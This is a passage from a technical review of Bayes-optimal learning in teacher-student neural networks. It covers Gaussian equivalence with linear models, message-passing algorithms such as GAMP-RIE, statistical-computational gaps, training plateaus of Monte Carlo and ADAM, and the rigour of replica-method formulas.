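*The spectrum of kernel random matrices* (2010) proved an approximation of this kind for kernel matrices. *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions* (Sahraee-Ardakan, Emami and colleagues, 2022) extended it and applied it to infinitely wide teachers, for which the posterior mean is kernel regression. When $n$ is proportional to $d$, the kernel matrix approaches the sum of a multiple of the identity, a constant matrix and a multiple of the Gram matrix. Kernel regression then makes the same predictions as a suitably regularised linear regression, so the linear method is Bayes-optimal on random test inputs. The two models also agree after every step of gradient descent. *An Equivalence Principle for the Spectrum of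 Random Inner-Product Kernel Matrices* (Lu and Yau, 2022) derived the eigenvalue distribution of kernel matrices when $n$ grows as $d^\ell$, the scale at which the degree-$\ell$ part has eigenvalues of order 1 according to the estimate above.

### Teachers of finite width

A teacher with $k$ proportional to $d$ has the same output covariances as an infinitely wide one, but its outputs are not a Gaussian process. Identifying individual hidden units might therefore let a student improve on linear regression, but probably not by much. Each unit has $d$ weights, so $n$ labels could determine at most a few units, each contributing only about $1/k$ of the variance of $g$.

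Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2023), in *Optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*, turn this into a replica calculation, which requires the joint distribution of the outputs of several posterior samples on a random input. Mathematicians had already proved Gaussian equivalence for networks with suitable fixed weights, including typical random ones. By the Nishimori identity, weights drawn from the posterior have the same overall distribution as the teacher's, so the equivalence should hold for each posterior sample too.

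The covariance between two samples, with weights $(v,w)$ and $(v',w')$, requires a further assumption. Their nonlinear parts have covariance

$$\frac1k\sum_{i,j}v_iv_j'\sum_{\ell\ge2}\frac{\mu_\ell^2}{\ell!}\Big(\frac{w_i\cdot w_j'}{d}\Big)^{\ell}.$$

Cui and colleagues conjecture that no specialisation occurs, so that every overlap $w_i\cdot w_j'/d$ is of order $1/\sqrt d$. They base the conjecture on the narrow networks of the previous section, where specialisation needs $n$ of order $kd$. For an odd activation function, the lowest nonlinear term is cubic, and the whole sum is at most of order $k\,d^{-3/2}$, which vanishes. Two posterior samples then have partly matching values of $\beta$ but unrelated nonlinear parts, and averaging over the posterior removes $g$ entirely.

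With a quadratic term, this bound is only of order $k/d$, so small overlaps alone are not enough. One must also show that $n$ labels contain almost no information about a matrix with $d^2/2$ entries. Cui and colleagues tested such a case, ReLU shifted to have mean zero, by sampling the posterior for $k=d=1000$, and the errors agreed well with their formula.

### The optimal error

Gaussian equivalence reduces the problem to the linear teacher solved earlier, with noise variance $(B+\Delta)/A$ relative to the signal. Let $u$ be that linear teacher's optimal error, the positive root of the earlier quadratic equation with $(B+\Delta)/A$ in place of $\Delta$. The Bayes-optimal error of the network, without label noise, is

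$$\varepsilon=B+A\,u .$$

Cui and colleagues give the same formula for independent input coordinates, except that they add $\Delta$ to the error. The overlap equation in their main text has an extra factor of $1/2$ that does not appear in their appendix's derivation. The formula does not depend on the teacher's width $k$, so the optimal error is the same for $k=d/2$ and $k=2d$.

For example, suppose the activation function has mean zero, variance 1 and $\mu_1^2=0.75$, and the labels are exact. Then $A=0.75$, $B=0.25$, and the equivalent linear problem has noise variance $1/3$. At $n=2d$ the root is $u\approx0.215$. The linear part contributes $0.75\times0.215\approx0.16$ to the error and the nonlinear part contributes its full variance of 0.25, so the total is about 0.41. As $n/d$ grows, the error approaches 0.25. For ReLU the corresponding limit is 0.091, which is also the plateau in narrow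 networks with many units before the units specialise.

The optimal student for the equivalent problem is ridge regression with a penalty of $(B+\Delta)/A$, the ratio of noise to signal. In the example, the penalty is $1/3$, even though the labels contain no noise.

| $n/d$ | Ridge with penalty 1/3 (optimal) | Penalty approaching 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0.576 | diverges |
| 2 | 0.411 | 0.500 |
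| 10 | 0.277 | 0.278 |

A penalty is useful even when the labels are exact. Without one, a linear model also fits its weights to $g$, and at $n=d$ its error diverges just as it does with real label noise.

Kernel regression does equally well with the right penalty. If the kernel comes from an activation function with linear and nonlinear variances $A_K$ and $B_K$, its matrix is approximately $A_KC+B_KI$. The nonlinear part of the kernel thus acts as a built-in penalty, and an explicit penalty $\lambda$ adds to it. The total matches the optimal ridge penalty when

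$$\lambda=A_K\,\frac{B+\Delta}{A}-B_K .$$

For a kernel based on the teacher's own activation function, the best penalty is $\lambda=\Delta$, so an infinitely wide student is optimal for a teacher whose width is comparable to $d$. A more strongly nonlinear kernel can require a negative penalty. With a sign-activation kernel and a $\tanh(2z)$ teacher, the best $\lambda$ is about $-0.24$, because the kernel's built-in penalty is too large. Regression on random features is worse than optimal for any penalty when the number of features is proportional to $d$. It matches the kernel only when the number of features is much larger than $d$.

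Cui and colleagues compared these predictions with simulations of $\tanh(2z)$ teachers that had $d=500$, 700 units per hidden layer and exact labels. Ridge and kernel regression, each with its best penalty, matched the Bayes-optimal curve. A neural network with 1,500 units per layer, trained by gradient descent with weight decay, did not improve on it.

If the labels are only the signs of the teacher's outputs, linear methods are nearly but not exactly optimal. In a case with two hidden layers, the probability of misclassifying an input exceeded the optimum by about 0.0001 for logistic regression and 0.001 for ridge. The limit on learning still applies, so with $A=0.75$ and $B=0.25$, even perfect knowledge of $\beta$ leaves one sign in six wrong.

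### More hidden layers

In a deeper teacher, every layer passes on part of the linear signal and adds a nonlinear part of its own. Suppose all weights have variance 1, and let $r_\ell$ be the variance of the pre-activations in layer $\ell$, starting from $r_1=1$. With $z$ standard Gaussian, define

$$r_{\ell+1}=\mathbb E\big[\sigma(\sqrt{r_\ell}\,z)^2\big],\qquad a_\ell=\mathbb E\big[\sigma'(\sqrt{r_\ell}\,z)\big],\qquad b_\ell=r_{\ell+1}-r_\ell a_\ell^2 .$$

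Here $a_\ell$ is the slope of the best linear approximation to layer $\ell$, and $b_\ell$ is the variance that this approximation misses. The signal and noise variances follow the recursion

$$A_\ell=a_\ell^2A_{\ell-1},\qquad B_\ell=a_\ell^2B_{\ell-1}+b_\ell,\qquad A_0=1,\quad B_0=0 .$$

After $L$ hidden layers, $A_L$ and $B_L$ replace $A$ and $B$ in the error formula. Noise from the lower layers passes through the linear parts of the layers above, so it shrinks along with the signal.

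For the activation function in the example, every $r_\ell$ equals 1 and each layer keeps three quarters of the signal variance, so $A_L=0.75^L$ and $B_L=1-0.75^L$. With two hidden layers, the optimal error is about 0.64 at $n=2d$ and cannot fall below about 0.44 at any larger multiple of $d$. With five hidden layers, these values rise to about 0.92 and 0.76. Even a student that knows the architecture of a deep random teacher can therefore learn almost nothing about it from this much data.

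### What has been proved

Camilli, Tieplova and Barbier (2023), in *Fundamental limits of overparametrized shallow neural networks for supervised learning*, proved the reduction for two-layer networks in which the student learns all the weights. They bound the difference between the free entropies of the network and the equivalent linear model by a constant times

$$\sqrt{\Big(1+\frac nd\Big)\Big(\frac nk+\frac{n}{d^{3/2}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\Big)} .$$

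Because of the term $n/k$, the hidden layer must have many more units than there are examples. The theorem therefore covers $n$ proportional to $d$ only if $k$ is much larger than $d$, which excludes the regime of Cui and colleagues. The theorem also assumes Gaussian inputs and weights, some label noise, a smooth odd activation function and an output that passes through a bounded function.

The 2025 paper *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models* removed the main restriction and extended the proof to any fixed number of layers. Let $d_m$ be the smallest of the input dimension and the layer widths. The mutual information per example differs between the two models by at most a constant times

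$$\Big(1+\sqrt{\frac{n}{d_m}}+\frac{n}{d_m}\Big)\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_m}} .$$

This vanishes when $n$ and all the widths grow in proportion to $d$. It also vanishes for larger datasets, as long as $n$ is much smaller than $d_m^{3/2}$, which is a million examples for $d_m=10{,}000$. The output no longer has to be bounded, but the activation function must still be odd with bounded first and second derivatives, which excludes ReLU.

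The proof replaces the hidden layers one at a time, starting from the top, with a linear map plus noise. Each replacement follows a continuous path along which the student remains matched to the teacher. The free entropy changes little along this path because it hardly fluctuates between datasets and because nearly orthogonal inputs still have nearly orthogonal activations after each layer.

The theorem compares a network trained on the network's data with a linear model trained on the linear model's data. It gives the optimal error but does not by itself show that ridge regression reaches this error on the network's data. For two-layer teachers, ridge regression does reach it. The average square error of any prediction that is linear in the labels depends only on the means and covariances of the outputs, and these are the same at every width when the readout weights are independent with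 mean zero and variance 1. Ridge regression therefore has the same average error as it does for an infinitely wide teacher, and Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues had already proved that it is optimal in that case.

### Scarce data and typical teachers

The same argument shows that the result implies little about neural networks in general. Ridge regression has the same average error for a teacher with ten hidden units as for one with thousands, but with ten units a nonlinear student can do much better. For ReLU and exact labels, the theory of narrow networks predicts that the optimal error is zero beyond roughly $n=10d$, while ridge regression cannot get below 0.091. Camilli and colleagues and Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues both point out that their reductions do not apply to teachers with a fixed number of units.

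Width alone does not make a teacher effectively linear either, because a few hidden units may dominate the output. Nguyen and Barbier find that, for activation functions with $\mu_2=0$, a student can recover unit $i$ only if

$$\frac nd\,\frac{v_i^2}{\Delta+\varepsilon}$$

exceeds a threshold that depends on the activation function. They scale the readout weights so that their squares sum to 1. In a teacher with 1,000 equal units, each $v_i^2$ is 0.001. A unit with $v_i^2=0.25$ would reach the threshold with 250 times fewer examples at the same total error. Their derivation assumes that $n$ is much larger than $d$, so it does not give exact thresholds for $n$ proportional to $d$. Still, it explains why the prior matters: independent Gaussian readout weights almost never produce a dominant unit.

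The near-orthogonality that hides $g$ arises because the inputs spread over all $d$ directions, with only a few examples per direction. Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues argue from their theorem that theorists need more structured inputs than these to explain why nonlinear methods outperform linear ones.

The equivalence also fails with more data, when $n$ grows as $d^2$ and non-Gaussian corrections become important. In simulations of this regime by Cui and colleagues, with $d=30$ and $k=20$, trained networks learned the teacher almost perfectly, while ridge regression still captured only its linear part.

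## Can practical algorithms reach the optimal error?

The Bayes-optimal error is the lowest average error a student can achieve with unlimited computing time. A practical algorithm usually starts from random weights and improves them step by step, and it may stop improving well above the optimal error. The theory helps to predict where it stops, because the equations for the order parameters can have several solutions. Only the solution with the highest free entropy gives the optimal error, and algorithms that start from random weights often end up at a different one.

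### Two maxima of the free entropy

The perceptron with $d$ binary weights and noiseless labels shows how this happens. Minimising the free entropy $\Phi(q,\hat q)$ over $\hat q$ leaves a function of only the overlap $q$ between student and teacher. Unless there are many training examples, this function has two maxima, one at $q=1$, where the student recovers the teacher's weights exactly, and one at a lower overlap.

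In this problem $Z$ is the fraction of the $2^d$ possible weight vectors that fit every label, so the height of a maximum measures how many vectors fit. At $q=1$ only the teacher is left, so $Z=2^{-d}$ and the height is $-\ln 2$. With few examples the other maximum is higher, because exponentially many other vectors fit and the data don't distinguish the teacher from them. The heights become equal at $n/d\approx1.245$, according to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025). Beyond this threshold, the maximum at lower overlap would correspond to fewer than one vector, which is impossible because the teacher always fits. The teacher is then the only solution in a typical problem, and the optimal error is zero. At the threshold, the labels have supplied $d$ bits, or about 0.80 bits each.

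The maximum at lower overlap persists beyond this threshold, and Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues found that it traps their message-passing algorithm until $n/d\approx1.493$. An algorithm that starts with no information about the teacher reaches this maximum first, and to get further it would have to cross a dip in the free entropy at higher overlaps. If the labels contain some noise and the dip has depth $\delta$ per weight, students in the dip are less probable by a factor of about $e^{-\delta d}$. A random walk that changes a few weights at a time therefore takes exponentially long in $d$ to cross it. Physicists call the worse solution metastable, like water that stays liquid below its freezing point.

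The range from 1.245 to 1.493 is a statistical-computational gap, where the labels determine the teacher completely but no known fast algorithm learns it perfectly. Solving the equations shows that the overlap at the lower maximum rises from about 0.69 at the start of the gap to about 0.87 at its end. A student at this maximum misclassifies 19 per cent of new inputs at the start of the gap and 12 per cent at its end.

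Some perceptrons have no gap. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues find that message passing reaches the optimal error at every $n/d$ when some weights are zero and the rest are Gaussian. *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (2025) notes that whether a gap exists depends on the activation function and on the values the weights can take.

### Approximate message passing

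Approximate message passing estimates the posterior mean of every weight without sampling. For a single-layer teacher, it keeps an estimate $\hat w$ of the weight vector and the posterior variance $V$, averaged over the weights. Each pass updates both in three steps.

1. Predict the pre-activation of every training example, $\omega_\mu=x_\mu\cdot\hat w/\sqrt d-V g_\mu$, where $g_\mu$ comes from the previous pass.
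2. Compare each prediction with the label. If the pre-activation $h$ has mean $\omega_\mu$ and variance $V$ before the student sees the label, the new value is $g_\mu=(\mathbb E[h\mid y_\mu]-\omega_\mu)/V$.
3. Combine these corrections into one noisy measurement per weight,

$$r=\hat w+\frac{1}{A\sqrt d}\sum_\mu g_\mu x_\mu,\qquad A=\frac1d\sum_\mu g_\mu^2,$$

and replace each $\hat w_j$ by the posterior mean of a weight measured as $r_j$ with noise variance $1/A$.

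The term $Vg_\mu$ in the first step removes the influence that example $\mu$ has already had on $\hat w$. Without it, the algorithm would count the same label again on every pass. The algorithm thus implements the cavity argument by predicting each label as if the student had not yet been trained on it. A pass takes about $nd$ multiplications, so the algorithm is fast.

For random inputs and large $d$, theorists can calculate the overlap after every pass. Steps 1 and 2 turn the current overlap $q$ into a measurement strength $\hat q=2\alpha\Psi'(q)$, and step 3 turns $\hat q$ into a new overlap $2\psi'(\hat q)$. These are the replica equations, solved by repeated substitution, so the algorithm can stop only at a stationary point of the replica free entropy. For the linear teacher with $\Delta=0.1$ and $n=2d$, the error falls from 1 to 0.355, 0.185, 0.125 and 0.101 in the first four passes.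 It then converges to the optimal 0.084, because the equations have only one solution in this case.

Aubin and colleagues extended the algorithm to committee machines. For two hidden units with binary weights, message passing fails to reach the optimal error between the earlier thresholds of 1.54 and 1.99, because it follows the equations iterated from an uninformed start. With many hidden units and Gaussian weights, the gap is much larger, because the solution without specialisation stays stable for every fixed ratio $n/(kd)$. Message passing therefore remains at the plateau error of 0.28 even after the optimal student has specialised, and they conclude that it cannot reach the optimum unless $n$ grows at least as fast as $k^2d$. They conjecture that a student with more hidden units than the teacher would do no better.

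### A fast algorithm for wide networks

When $k$ is proportional to $d$ and $n$ to $d^2$, a student can learn the teacher's linear and quadratic parts without recovering any single hidden unit. The theory of Barbier, Camilli and colleagues describes such a student with a solution called universal, because its error does not depend on the detailed distribution of the weights. A second solution, called specialised, describes students whose units align with the teacher's.

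For quadratic activations there is a fast algorithm that reaches the optimum. It is GAMP-RIE, which Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, built by combining message passing with a method for removing noise from matrices. It relies on the fact that a quadratic network is linear in the matrix $S=\frac1k\sum_iw_iw_i^\top$. After centring and rescaling, each label is

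$$\tilde y_\mu=\operatorname{tr}(Z_\mu S)+\text{noise},\qquad Z_\mu=\frac{x_\mu x_\mu^\top-I}{\sqrt d}.$$

The student therefore has to solve a regression problem in which the unknown is a matrix. GAMP-RIE starts from a random estimate $\hat S$ and repeats the following steps.

1. Predict every label from $\hat S$, again subtracting the label's own earlier influence.
2. Divide each prediction error by its expected variance to get $g_\mu$, and form the matrix $R=\hat S+\frac{1}{dA}\sum_\mu g_\mu Z_\mu$, where $A$ is now $2/d^2$ times the sum of the $g_\mu^2$. This matrix behaves like the true $S$ plus a symmetric matrix of Gaussian noise with strength $\tau=1/(2A)$.
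3. Remove noise from $R$. Keep its eigenvectors and replace each eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $\lambda-2\tau h(\lambda)$, where $h(\lambda)$ is the average of $1/(\lambda-t)$ over the other eigenvalues $t$. The result is the new $\hat S$.

Noise spreads the eigenvalues, and the third step moves them back together. It shrinks the largest eigenvalues, where $h$ is positive, and increases the smallest, where $h$ is negative. For Gaussian weights, no other estimator of $S$ from $R$ has a lower mean square error. The eigenvectors of $R$ cannot be improved because the prior favours no direction.

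Maillard and colleagues found a single solution of the equations for all the sizes and noise levels they examined, so the algorithm reaches the Bayes-optimal error. The analysis assumes, without a full proof, that the matrices $Z_\mu$ act like independent Gaussian ones. A student also gains nothing by specialising to individual hidden units of a quadratic teacher with Gaussian weights, because rotating those units into one another leaves $S$ unchanged. With exact labels, gradient descent from random weights had twice the Bayes-optimal error, as a single posterior sample would. Averaging the outputs of many runs brought the error very near the optimum.

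Barbier, Camilli and colleagues adapted GAMP-RIE to other activation functions. Their version first estimates the constant and linear parts of the teacher, using ridge regression for the linear part, and subtracts both from the labels. It then runs GAMP-RIE on the remainder, treating the cubic and higher parts as extra label noise. For ReLU, this extra noise has a variance of only about 0.011. If $\mu_2=0$, there is no quadratic part to learn and the method reduces to linear regression.

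The adapted algorithm has the error of the universal solution, even after the optimal student has specialised. The optimal error can then be much lower. For ReLU with $k=d/2$, $n=5d^2$, noise variance $\Delta=10^{-4}$ and equal readout weights, the universal error is 0.0122 and the optimal error is 0.000011. Nearly all of the universal error comes from the cubic and higher parts, which the algorithm is not designed to learn.

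### Monte Carlo and ADAM from random starts

Monte Carlo sampling and gradient descent can both use the higher parts, so either could in principle find the specialised solution. Barbier and colleagues tested them on networks with $k=d/2$. For sampling they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows gradients to make long moves through weight space. One test used ReLU activation, $n=3d^2$, noise $\Delta=0.1$ and readout weights that took four values. Another used $\tanh(2z)$ activation, $n=2.5d^2$, the same noise and equal readout weights.

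In both tests the error, estimated as half that of a single sample, fell quickly to the universal value and plateaued there. It later fell slowly towards the specialised value, but this took much longer at larger $d$. The plateau also appeared when the teacher's hidden weights were binary and the sampler wrongly assumed Gaussian ones, as expected if the universal solution is the trap. With a sampler designed for binary weights, runs specialised only if they started from the teacher. For some sample sizes, runs started from random binary weights had errors above the universal value, which GAMP-RIE still reached.

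The second method was ADAM, a widely used form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. The test used $n=5d^2$ and $\Delta=10^{-4}$, the teacher had equal readout weights, and the student learned its own. ADAM's error also plateaued, at a level that depended on the activation function. For ReLU, the plateau was at twice the universal error, which is the error of a single network sampled from the metastable state. For $\tanh(2z)$, it was close to the universal error, which is half the error of a single posterior sample.

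Without specialisation, a student can learn only the linear part of the $\tanh(2z)$ teacher, so the teacher's nonlinear part, with variance of about 0.10, remains as error. A student with an unrelated nonlinear part of the same size would add another 0.10. ADAM's plateau is too low to include most of this second contribution, so the trained network must be nearly linear. This fits the results for $n$ proportional to $d$, where a well-regularised linear method is optimal without any averaging. It is an open question why ADAM does less well when there is a quadratic part to learn.

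For ReLU, a wider student can reduce this factor of 2 towards 1. Barbier and colleagues trained students of several widths on a teacher with $d=200$ and $k=100$, using $n=4d^2$, $\Delta=0.03$ and equal readout weights. A student with 500 hidden units had about the same error as an average over five posterior samples from the metastable state, which is $6/5$ of the universal value. They attribute this to the wide network containing roughly five students of the teacher's size, which its readout weights average. More width brought the error closer to the universal value, but the students still did not specialise.

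With two hidden layers, Monte Carlo and ADAM stopped in different states. The activation was a rescaled $\tanh(2z)$, both layers had width $d/2$, and $n=4d^2$. At $\Delta=0.2$, Monte Carlo found a state in which the first layer had partly recovered the teacher's weights and the second had not. The theory also has a solution of this kind, with an error of 0.2. In these runs, the sampler moved on towards full specialisation only at $d=50$. At $\Delta=10^{-4}$, ADAM did not find the intermediate state and stopped near the universal error as $d$ grew.

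### How the escape time grows

A plateau is a real obstacle only if the time needed to leave it grows very fast with $d$. Barbier and colleagues counted the updates a run needed to first beat the universal solution, then fitted the counts separately with an exponential in $d$ and a power of $d$. For ADAM they used ReLU networks with $n=5d^2$ and $\Delta=10^{-4}$, and chose the fastest batch size at each $d$. For Monte Carlo they used a polynomial activation with quadratic and cubic parts, $n=d^2$ and $\Delta=0.1$. In both cases they fixed the readout weights to the teacher's. The table gives the misfit $\chi^2$ (smaller means a better fit) for the middle of three success criteria.

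| Readout weights | ADAM, exponential | ADAM, power law | Monte Carlo, exponential | Monte Carlo, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 9.0 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 7.3 |
| $+1$ or $-1$ | 6.8 | 17.4 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Gaussian | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

For equal and for $\pm1$ readout weights, the exponential fitted better under every criterion, but some of the ADAM misfits are large, so neither curve describes those times very well. For Gaussian readout weights, the tests are inconclusive. The power law fitted better under the other two criteria for ADAM, and the two curves were almost equally good for Monte Carlo. In theory, the Gaussian case should be easier because, with continuous readout weights, units with large weights specialise first and the others follow gradually, and the solution with the highest free entropy always has the lowest error.

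These results come from moderate dimensions, where an exponential and a steep power law can look alike. They also depend on the training set-up. ADAM needed $10^4$ to $10^5$ updates to specialise with fixed readout weights, and at least ten times as many when the student also had to learn equal readout weights.

Narrow networks show a similar delay. In the experiments of Pérez Ortiz and colleagues, gradient descent needed more than twice as many examples as the optimal student to specialise. Langevin dynamics from random weights also specialised late, although single runs took up to 58 hours. For the error function, the theory has a metastable solution that could trap these runs. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues suggest that a full explanation may need a calculation without replica symmetry, and that gradient descent may be drawn to rare weight configurations that their theory does not describe.

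### Could a better algorithm close the gap?

All of this evidence concerns particular algorithms, and their failure does not prove that others would fail. Aubin and colleagues treat the optimality of message passing among fast algorithms as a conjecture. They base it on previously studied matched models, where no gradient, spectral or convex method had achieved a lower error than message passing, even with oversized students. They also point out that in other problems, discovering a gap led researchers to invent algorithms that closed it.

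Proving that every fast algorithm fails would be extremely hard. It is easy to check whether a binary weight vector fits all the labels, so a proof that no fast algorithm can find one would also show that P differs from NP. But mathematicians can rule out restricted classes of algorithms. In *Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model*, Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and colleagues (2022) studied a perceptron without a teacher, where the task is to find binary weights that keep every weighted sum within fixed bounds. They proved that no stable algorithm, meaning one whose output changes little when the data change slightly, succeeds above a certain density of constraints. That density is far below the point where solutions stop existing and close to the best that known algorithms achieve.

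Algorithms outside this class may still succeed, and *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (2024) says that further work could close the apparent gap in such models. It also describes how free entropy calculations can mislead. When constraints are few, fast algorithms for the symmetric perceptron find solutions in a cluster that makes up a vanishing fraction of the total, so the properties of typical solutions do not determine how hard the search is. Algorithms cannot rely on such a cluster in the noiseless teacher-student perceptron beyond 1.245, where the teacher is typically the only solution left.

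The conjecture in its most general form also has a known counterexample, phase retrieval. The teacher there has a single quadratic unit, so each label gives the size of $w\cdot x$ but not its sign. For Gaussian weights and exact labels, Maillard and colleagues report that perfect learning is possible from $n/d=1$, whereas message passing needs $n/d$ of about 1.13. In 2021, Song and colleagues published a polynomial-time algorithm that succeeds down to $n/d=1$. It uses lattice reduction, a technique for finding relations with whole-number coefficients among real numbers.

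A small example with $d=2$ shows why this works. Suppose the inputs are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and the labels give the sizes of the three weighted sums as 3, 5 and 2. The third input is the sum of the first two, so the third weighted sum must be the sum of the first two. The only choices of signs that satisfy this are $3-5=-2$ and its reversal, $-3+5=2$, so the weights are $(3,-5)$ or $(-3,5)$. In $d$ dimensions, any $d+1$ inputs satisfy a similar linear relation. There are about $2^d$ combinations of signs, too many to try one by one, but lattice reduction can find the right one quickly if the labels are known to enough digits.

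The standard reply is that such methods do not tolerate noise. Among the $2^d$ sign combinations, many wrong ones satisfy the relation almost exactly, with errors that shrink roughly as $2^{-d}$. For $d=50$, these errors are about $10^{-15}$, so noise in the fifteenth decimal place could hide the correct signs. Message passing loses accuracy only gradually as noise increases. Lattice reduction also needs labels with many digits, but the binary perceptron's labels are single bits. The conjecture about message passing therefore has to exclude problems with exact real-valued labels, or apply only to algorithms that tolerate some noise.

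## How reliable are the formulas, and how far do they apply?

We need to know the Bayes-optimal error to say that an algorithm falls short of it, but for wide networks with $n$ proportional to $d^2$, most formulas for this error have not been proved. Barbier and colleagues derived theirs with the replica method and state how much they trust each case. The table combines their assessment with the existing theorems. All entries assume the matched setting.

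| Teacher | Examples | Status of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Single layer | $n\propto d$ | Proved |
| Wide layers, smooth odd activation | $n\propto d$ | Proved |
| One wide layer, quadratic activation, Gaussian weights | $n\propto d^2$ | Proved |
| One wide layer, $\mu_2=0$ (such as tanh) | $n\propto d^2$ | Conjectured exact, with a partial proof |
| Any fixed number of wide layers, $\mu_0=\mu_1=\mu_2=0$ | $n\propto d^2$ | Conjectured exact |
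| One wide layer, $\mu_2\neq0$ (such as ReLU) | $n\propto d^2$ | Possibly approximate |
| Two wide layers, $\mu_0=\mu_2=0$ but $\mu_1\neq0$ (such as tanh) | $n\propto d^2$ | Possibly approximate |

In May 2026, Nguyen and Barbier wrote that only a few rigorous results existed for wide Bayesian networks, all in simpler settings. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (July 2026) uses a different scaling, in which the sum over hidden units is divided by $k$ instead of $\sqrt k$, and proves that infinitely wide networks and networks of polynomial width can then learn the same Boolean functions. The equivalence holds up to polynomial factors, so it does not give exact errors.

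### The partial proof

Barbier and colleagues outline a proof for one hidden layer with equal readout weights and $\mu_0=\mu_1=\mu_2=0$. Let $B(q)=\sum_{\ell\ge3}\mu_\ell^2q^\ell/\ell!$. The formula they want to prove is

$$\frac{1}{kd}\,\mathbb E\ln Z\;\to\;\max_q\min_{\hat q}\Big\{\psi(\hat q)-\tfrac12q\hat q-\frac{n}{2kd}\ln\!\big[2\pi e\,(\Delta+B(1)-B(q))\big]\Big\}.$$

This formula has the same form as the single-layer formula, with $B(q)$ in place of $q$ in the term for the labels. For Gaussian weights, its stationary points satisfy the equations for narrow networks with many units. This explains why Pérez Ortiz and colleagues found that the narrow and wide theories agree when $\mu_2=0$.

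The outline follows the adaptive interpolation proof for single-layer networks, but it assumes two steps without proving them. In a single-layer network, the pre-activation is a weighted sum of the inputs, so integration by parts can remove Gaussian inputs from the calculation. This method fails for a two-layer network because the output is a nonlinear function of the inputs. Barbier and colleagues therefore assume that the outputs of the teacher and of a posterior sample are jointly Gaussian. They also assume that the covariance of these outputs stays close to $B(q)$ along the whole interpolation path.

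### Gaussian outputs

The full replica theory makes the same Gaussian assumption for any number of posterior samples that receive the same random input. As for $n\propto d$, the covariance between the outputs of two networks with the same readout weights is $\sum_{\ell\ge1}\mu_\ell^2R_\ell/\ell!$, where

$$R_\ell=\frac1k\sum_{i,j}v_iv_j\Big(\frac{w_i\cdot w_j'}{d}\Big)^{\ell}.$$

Cui and colleagues attributed the failure of Gaussian equivalence at $n\propto d^2$ to non-Gaussian corrections. Barbier and colleagues instead treated the outputs as Gaussian and accounted for the nonlinear learning through their covariance.

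They tested this with $d=300$, $k=150$, $n=3d^2$, noise variance $\Delta=0.1$ and a ReLU shifted to have mean zero. They sampled a student from the posterior and computed its output and the teacher's on 50,000 test inputs. The distributions of the teacher's output and of the part of the student's output uncorrelated with it both matched the predicted Gaussians. To test the joint distribution, they computed the average of $\exp(t_0f_0+t_1f_1)$, where $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the outputs of teacher and student, on a grid of values of $t_0$ and $t_1$ between 0 and 1. It differed from the Gaussian prediction by 1.5 per cent on average. This is good evidence that the prediction holds for typical outputs of the teacher and one student, but the tests would not detect deviations in very rare outputs or in the joint distribution of many students.

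The assumption also holds only if many units contribute to the output. If one hidden unit dominates, the output is close to a nonlinear function of a single Gaussian variable, so it is not Gaussian.

### Overlaps between different units

The next approximation is to drop the terms with $i\neq j$ in $R_\ell$ for every $\ell\ge3$. A student unit may align with one teacher unit, but its overlaps with all the others should be of order $1/\sqrt d$. By the same estimate as for $n\propto d$, the dropped terms then contribute at most about $k\,d^{-\ell/2}$ to $R_\ell$. For $d=200$ and $k=100$, this is 0.035 for $\ell=3$ but 0.5 for $\ell=2$, so the quadratic term needs separate treatment.

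Simulations support this step. Barbier and colleagues ran Monte Carlo simulations of ReLU networks of this size, starting from the teacher's weights, and tracked $R_1$ to $R_5$. With $n=d^2$ and equal readout weights, $R_3$, $R_4$ and $R_5$ fell to zero, as expected for a student that has not specialised. With $n=3d^2$ and Gaussian readout weights, they settled at the predicted non-zero values.

For equal readout weights, Nguyen and Barbier prove that the mean square overlap between different units is at most of order $1/d$. This bound alone does not rule out a student unit that partly aligns with several teacher units at once, in which case the third powers of those overlaps would matter. They also rederive the equations for $\mu_2=0$ without replicas, by leaving out one unit at a time, but they still assume that each unit's overlap with its own counterpart hardly fluctuates.

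### A simplified distribution for the quadratic part

If $\mu_2\neq0$, the output also depends on the matrix $S=\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_iv_iw_iw_i^\top$. The replica calculation then needs the joint distribution of the matrices $S^a$ of all the copies, given the overlaps between their units. Nobody knows how to handle this distribution exactly, because fixing $\operatorname{tr}(S^aS^b)$ constrains products of four weights.

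Barbier and colleagues replace it with a simpler distribution. They give each matrix the distribution it would have if the weights were Gaussian, and multiply the joint density by $\exp\big(\frac\tau2\operatorname{tr}(S^aS^b)\big)$ for each pair of copies. They choose $\tau$ so that the average of $\operatorname{tr}(S^aS^b)$ is correct, but higher moments can still be wrong.

They also examined a cruder version, which treats the entries of $S$ above the diagonal as independent. For ReLU networks with four different readout values, it predicted that specialisation would start at a larger sample size than it did in simulations, and its overlaps fitted less well. If $\mu_2=0$, as it is for tanh, both versions give the same formula, which is one reason to trust the theory more for tanh than for ReLU.

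The predicted errors agree closely with Monte Carlo simulations, but most runs started from the teacher's weights. Such a run can remain in the specialised state even where the theory predicts that another solution has higher free entropy. It therefore tests the error of the specialised solution, but not the exact sample size at which this solution becomes optimal. Deeper networks have also been tested only at small sizes. With three hidden layers, the simulations used $d=50$, or $d=30$ where the sampler would otherwise have stayed at its starting point.

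### Where the theory disagrees with a theorem

For a quadratic activation and Gaussian weights, the proved formula rules out specialisation at every width and sample size. The equations of Barbier and colleagues for general activation functions agree when $k$ is larger than about $d$, but for smaller $k$ their numerical solution wrongly assigns the highest free entropy to a specialised student.

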